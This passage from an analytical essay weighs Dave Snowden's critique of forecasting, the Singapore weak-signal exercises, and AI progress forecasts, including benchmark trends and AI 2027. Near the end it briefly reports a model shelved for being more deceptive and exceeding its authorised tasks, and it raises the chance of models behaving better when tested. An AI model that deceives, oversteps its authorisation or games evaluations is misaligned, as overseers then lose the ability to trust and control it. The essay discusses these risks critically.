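9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

About five out of six alerts are false, even though the monitor sounds accurate, because situations that are about to shift are so rare. The table shows how that share changes if the monitor wrongly flags fewer stable situations or if shifts are more common. The monitor catches 90% of shifts in every row.

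| Situations about to shift, out of 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Even the monitor in the first row is useful. An alert raises the chance that a situation is about to shift from 1% to 15%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.1%.

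Whether an alert is worth responding to depends on what the response costs. If responding costs *c* and catching a real shift saves *L*, a response pays on average when the probability of a shift is above *c*/*L*. If catching a shift saves $20,000, a $1,000 response is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the organisation should check every alert even though most are false. If a response costs $5,000, the probability has to be above 25%, and the same alerts no longer justify a response.

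Working out the difference between Snowden's cancer test and his investment requires probabilities. A one-in-six chance and a one-in-600 chance might both be described as plausible, but they call for different responses.

Monitoring still has one advantage over forecasting. A forecaster has to define an event in advance, whereas a monitor can detect a change that nobody had thought to ask about, although it does not show where the change will lead. But the organisation can learn its monitor's error rates only from past alerts, and there are none for a kind of change that has never happened before. The threshold for such a change is therefore a guess, like the probability a forecaster sets aside for "none of the above".

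### The Singapore experiment

Snowden and Klein tested some of these ideas with Singapore's defence ministry, which wanted to know whether a set of group exercises would help people notice weak signals and act on them. They reported the results with Chew Lock Pin and Cheryl Ann Teh in a chapter of *Thinking about the Future*, edited by Tan and Hoo (2008).

Seven groups of four or five people took part, all from military or homeland security agencies. Four groups worked on a military plan adapted from a staff college exercise that many of them already knew. The enemy was going to attack in an unconventional way, and the organisers scattered hints of this through the material. The other three groups had to work out the nature, place and time of a terrorist attack while the organisers kept sending them information, some of it irrelevant or wrong. Each session lasted about three hours. The groups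 worked normally for a while before the organisers introduced the exercises:

- In Crystal Ball, the organisers told a group that its information was right but its assessment was wrong, and asked for another explanation.
- In Ritualised Dissent, a spokesperson presented the group's ideas to another group, then turned around and listened in silence while that group attacked them.
- In Attractors/Barriers framing, the group described what was drawing people towards an outcome or keeping them from it, and which of these things it could control.
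- In Situation Awareness Calibration, each person separately answered questions about the team's goal, the current threat and what the situation would look like in 24 hours or a month.
- In Future Backwards, the group traced the turning points that had led to the present, then imagined an impossibly good future and an impossibly bad one. It worked backwards from each, one turning point at a time, until it reached a point in the real past.

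Snowden developed Future Backwards as an alternative to scenario planning, and it closely resembles the "alternative history" exercise that Kurtz and Snowden had described in 2003. It is also a form of backcasting, which he criticises elsewhere, but its two futures are meant to be implausible, so people are unlikely to adopt either as a target.

During the sessions, 34 participants wrote 77 anecdotes about what they had noticed. Typically, about half of a group had spotted the weak signals early. One person had worked out the enemy's intention by the end of the first run. Yet the groups either discussed and dismissed the signals or did not mention them.

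Once the exercises began, weak signals appeared more often in the plans on the whiteboards, and people who had said little started to speak up. After Crystal Ball, participants in the terrorism scenario noticed that the critical date was Singapore's National Day. After Ritualised Dissent, two teams rewrote their plans to allow for surprises and came fairly close to predicting how the exercise would end. Participants liked Future Backwards best and found Attractors/Barriers framing hard to understand.

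The measured gains were smaller. "Calibration" here means how far team members shared an accurate picture of the situation, not how well their probabilities matched events. It rose slightly in five of the seven teams, by an average of 10%, and fell in the other two.

One team rejected every new insight, including those from a panel of senior outside experts, and believed that the panel had endorsed its plan. When the organisers questioned the team's members separately, their views differed widely, and one member had come close to predicting the outcome.

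This is good evidence that groups can ignore what their own members know. It supports Snowden's advice to collect observations separately, although a forecaster could do the same by asking each person privately for a probability. It also suggests that better monitoring is often not enough. Snowden and his colleagues came to distinguish between seeing a signal, paying attention to it and acting on it, and the stubborn team failed at the last two.

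The experiment is much weaker evidence that the exercises work. It involved only seven teams, and Klein's and Snowden's companies, which had supplied the exercises, also helped observe the results. The chapter mentions a control group but never describes it. Most of the comparisons are between the same team before and after an exercise, and by then the team had also had more time to think and, at least in the terrorism scenario, had received more information.

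The organisers had also planted the signals, so they knew which ones mattered. In ordinary life most odd events mean nothing, and a team that took all of them seriously would be overwhelmed. The chapter names oversensitivity as a danger but gives no figures for false alarms.

The experiment also did not test the main part of Snowden's alternative. Nobody ran a safe-to-fail probe or compared the teams with forecasters. The scenarios had scripted endings, unlike complex systems as he defines them. The chapter uses the word "anticipatory" in preference to "predictive", but it still counts coming close to the right prediction as a sign that an exercise had helped.

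### Users and sellers

Snowden has a financial interest in these methods. His firm, The Cynefin Company, builds methods and tools, and the field guide lists Cynefin and SenseMaker as the firm's registered trademarks. In the 2014 post, he held back some details about how SenseMaker supports anticipatory awareness because he wanted to extend the existing patents first. His financial interest is a reason to give more weight to people who have only used the methods, though it doesn't make the methods bad.

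Two senior officials who admire Snowden have described mixed results. Peter Ho, whose doubts about scenarios helped start Singapore's horizon-scanning programme, recalls in Tan and Hoo's book that early Cynefin workshops for the defence ministry and others "came up short on tangible results". He thought the timing might have been wrong, and kept working with Snowden. Stephen Quest, the head of the Joint Research Centre, writes in his foreword to the field guide that when he first heard Snowden speak in 2010, he liked the ideas but could not see how to apply them. He later ran a pilot that collected customers' stories about the Commission's IT services. The pilot helped shape the department's strategy but did not become part of its normal work.

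Estuarine mapping is harder to evaluate because it keeps changing. In an early post about it for The Cynefin Company, Snowden said he expected to amend it every month or so for the next couple of years. A researcher who spent two years testing one version might find that nobody used it any more.

The monitoring would be easier to test. An organisation that already uses SenseMaker could record every alert for a few years, along with every important change that came without one. It could also give the same stories to a group of good forecasters, ask them each month for the probability of a significant shift in each area, and compare their forecasts with the software's alerts.

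## What the argument means for forecasts about AI

Snowden has said a good deal about artificial intelligence but very little about when it will reach particular abilities. The closest he seems to have come is a quip in Cognitive Edge's *Swarm ‘intelligence’ 2 of 2* (2019). He wrote that the question of whether computers will surpass human intelligence in the next few decades is already compromised, because people plan to "meet them half way" by handing their judgement to processes and devices. He does not appear to have discussed AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) or AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, so applying his argument to them goes beyond anything he has said.

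### What Snowden says about AI

Snowden's main claim, made in an undated post for The Cynefin Company, is that AI is inductive "almost by definition" and that abduction appears to be uniquely human. Someone reasons by induction when they draw white beans from a bag and conclude that all the beans in it are white. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprise, as when someone finds a white bean on the floor, knows that a nearby bag holds only white beans, and guesses that the bean came from there. Snowden (2026) repeated the contrast on a slide in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote*. Felin and Holweg (2024) make a similar case in academic form, calling AI largely backward-looking and imitative.

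HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, an interviewer's summary of a conversation with Snowden, puts the argument most bluntly, saying that AI is "not going to see novelty". Snowden is recorded making a similar point in Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), where he said that AI cannot think abductively, and that people can because they do not rely on probability forecasts from past cases.

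In the same interview he said he would worry less if AI were going to be intelligent. He thought the main danger was that people would depend on it and lose their own abilities, and gave the example that he can smell snow coming but his children cannot. The HappySignals summary mentions strong evidence that AI users lose moral judgement, but does not identify it. In 2019 Snowden ranked AI with nuclear war and global warming as an existential threat, and compared it to the trading algorithms he blames for a financial meltdown.

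Snowden also sees a use for AI in his alternative to prediction. He told Amplifying Cognition that software given carefully chosen historical examples could alert people when a similar pattern begins to form. He added that whatever takes the least energy is likely to happen next, and that this is "probably more predictable than the scenario". He himself forecast that there would probably be two more plagues in his lifetime.

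### Novelty and the proofs of 2026

The claim that AI will not see novelty is a prediction about a technology, with no date or probability. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. No training data contained the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

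A result from October is even harder to describe as imitation. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could do substantially better than the standard methods on two basic problems, 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and finding the shortest paths between all points in a network. They had built many other results on those assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that both were false, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). The improvement is tiny (the exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992), but the model proved something considered unlikely in most of the literature it was trained on.

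Snowden could answer that people posed these problems, and that mathematics is not a complex system in his sense. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check it, so a system can try many ideas and discard the failures. Nobody can check a reading of a city's mood that way. He could also say that seeing novelty means noticing something nobody had asked about, as when an observer spots the gorilla in a lung scan.

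This reply saves part of the claim by narrowing it. Finding a proof involves guessing which intermediate statements might be true and worth proving, which fits Snowden's description of abduction as generating hypotheses. He now needs to draw the boundary between questions somebody has posed and questions nobody has. The boundary has also moved within Cynefin. *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable* (2026), by The Cynefin Company's team, said that humans must lead even in complicated situations and that machines only assist, but a hard proof is a very clear example of a complicated problem.

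None of this affects Snowden's argument about forecasting much. Even if AI were excellent at finding new ideas, the course of its development could still be impossible to forecast. Surprising new ideas would strengthen his argument, because they can change the rules that a forecaster was relying on.

### Measured trends

AI forecasts that start from what systems can do now and how fast that is changing should suit Snowden best. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. It found that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour.

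Extending that line by 20 months, to November 2026, gives 2^(20/7), or about seven hours. METR's data also showed signs of faster recent progress, and a doubling time of four months would give 2^5, or 32 hours (four working days). By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so either line would have been a much better guide than assuming that progress would stop. But the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than four after less than two years.

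Scores on a single test can change much faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

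Would an earlier test have given a forecaster any warning? On its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, the best reported scores rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. Percentages get squeezed near 0 and 100, so it is better to compare odds, meaning the share solved divided by the share not solved. The odds on the older test grew about 44% a month. Starting ARC-AGI-3 at 1% and applying the same growth for eight months gives

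0.0101 × 1.443⁸ ≈ 0.19

which corresponds to a score of about 16%. A forecaster who had somehow known the older test's whole history would still have been far too low. The direction was predictable and the speed was not, at least from this one comparison.

Snowden's complaint about targets applies here too. Companies want high scores on well-known tests and may improve faster on them than on the work the tests are supposed to represent. Because scores differ by 30 points between the two setups, a forecaster also has to say which one counts. Forecasters can deal with both problems by using several tests and stating the conditions.

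### Dated probabilities

Other forecasts give a date and a probability for a defined event. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

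These views are compatible, since Legg gives later dates a 35% chance and the two may not mean the same thing by AGI. The outcome in 2028 will not settle who judged better. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Legg would get 0.12 if the event happened and 0.42 if it did not, while somebody who had said 50% would get 0.25 either way. It takes around forty forecasts at 65% to tell a forecaster whose events happen 65% of the time from one whose events happen half the time, and AGI will arrive at most once. Researchers can only check whether people who make such forecasts do well on nearer questions.

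The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments, failed to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to the results AI systems actually achieved.

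| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% and 24.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress, and the well-known forecasters did worse than the specialists on every question. The institute also found no link between accuracy on the near-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so nobody can use this record to decide whose estimate of the risk of human extinction to trust.

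The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its first results, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid-progress scenario for 2030, 28% to a slow one, and the rest to something in between.

### AI 2027 and stories about society

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast told as a month-by-month story. An invented American company automates its own programming in early 2027 and then most of its research. China steals one of its models, the US government becomes involved, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though only a few hold much power.

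Snowden's case against scenarios applies to *AI 2027* more than to any trend line. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though every step looks likely to the reader. People also remember the title, so they could easily take 2027 as the authors' settled prediction, although Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

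The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has checked its predictions, which few scenario writers do. Early in 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, on the quantities it could measure, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It had already built a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its earlier model had. In spring 2026 it moved its dates earlier again. One of Snowden's main worries was that people filter out the evidence against their scenarios. An organisation that keeps revising its estimates in public, in both directions, has not done that, although a critic may say it is changing the story to fit events.

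The political parts are much harder to grade because they depend on what a few governments and companies decide and how each responds to the others. Farrell (2026) describes the same difficulty in his own field in *International relations has a problem with the future*. He thinks it is hopeless to test possible futures against each other early in a transition because the feedback loops driving the change are so hard to predict. He wants scholars to produce many incompatible accounts for policymakers to draw on. *AI 2027* offers one sequence of events with two endings, which is fewer accounts than he recommends.

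Some social responses to AI may still follow a familiar course. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes a recurring sequence that David Woods and Sidney Dekker found when opaque technology entered complex, critical workplaces. The tool raises expectations but creates new complications, and staff invent workarounds for them. The workarounds hide the complications from managers until something unexpected happens, and people then blame human error. Allspaw constructed his AI examples to fit the sequence, so they illustrate it but don't test it. If the sequence does hold, it is a propensity in Snowden's sense, and a manager could prepare for it without knowing which workaround will fail.

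### Unpredictable, or just too slow?

The 2022 forecasts failed badly, but the pattern of their errors doesn't clearly support Snowden's argument. If AI progress were simply unpredictable, we would expect errors in both directions. All four forecasts in the table underestimated progress, and the specialists' errors were smaller. This suggests that information about where AI was heading existed and that many people gave it too little weight, which is an error forecasters can correct. The same participants expected too much from some climate technologies, so they were not sceptical about technology in general.

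Someone who gives an event a 2.3% chance is very confident that it will not happen, so "too cautious" is also an odd description of the superforecasters. In Snowden's terms, they had converged prematurely on slow progress, and they could have corrected this by spreading their probabilities more widely.

However, four questions are not much evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four results would occur, but that calculation assumes the results were independent. The same advances in language models drove all four, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise. *AI 2027* then predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, and a forecaster who had learned from the 2022 tournament only to expect faster progress might have made the same mistake.

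So the record supports forecasts about the direction of AI progress over a year or two, with wide ranges for its speed. It provides little evidence about the reliability of forecasts for 2040, and almost none about forecasts of how societies will respond to AI, where Snowden's argument is strongest.

### Preparing without a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reach practical conclusions close to Snowden's through different reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects on the economy will take decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They think policymakers should not base drastic measures on forecasts that experts disagree about so deeply. They want governments to build resilience instead, through stronger defences against cyberattacks, better incident reporting,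 and other steps that would help in many futures. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so a forecast that leads to such a policy can do harm if it turns out to be wrong.

In his January 2026 slides, Snowden similarly advises building networks of human observers for ordinary purposes and activating them in a crisis. He also writes that people do not respond to distant threats, which may be a reason to prefer preparations that are useful right away.

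But resilience also takes time and money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on each danger. A government that expects AI to spread over thirty years can train inspectors as the need arises. One that takes Legg's 65% seriously has about a year, which is too little time for most institutions to hire staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in slow adoption is also a forecast, and their policy looks much worse if that forecast is wrong. Ord starts from a similar uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. He told Wiblin that self-improving AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is reason enough to prepare now, including with a moratorium on superintelligence.

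Irreversible failure raises a more basic difficulty for Snowden. Running more probes raises the chance that one works, but if each carries even a small risk of irreversible disaster, it also raises the chance of disaster. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of getting through 50 trials without a disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Snowden would not call these safe-to-fail experiments, and given his remark about existential threats he would presumably refuse to run them. But he would first have to forecast which experiments could end in catastrophe, and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

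His defenders can reply that developers can learn about a system without releasing it, by testing it in a contained setting. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after such tests. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI made this decision because of a warning sign in a system it had already built, and did not need a date for AGI to do so. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

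Yet OpenAI shelved the model because of what it might do once customers had it. Test results matter only as evidence of how a model will behave in use, so acting on them involves a prediction, though a short-range one about a single system. Such predictions also have limits. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

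Snowden could accept most of that, since he allows predictions about aspects of a system and wants people to check them quickly. Lead time is the harder problem. OpenAI could act at once because it only had to withhold a product, but a regulator that needs two years to hire and train inspectors has to start before anyone has built the models they will inspect.
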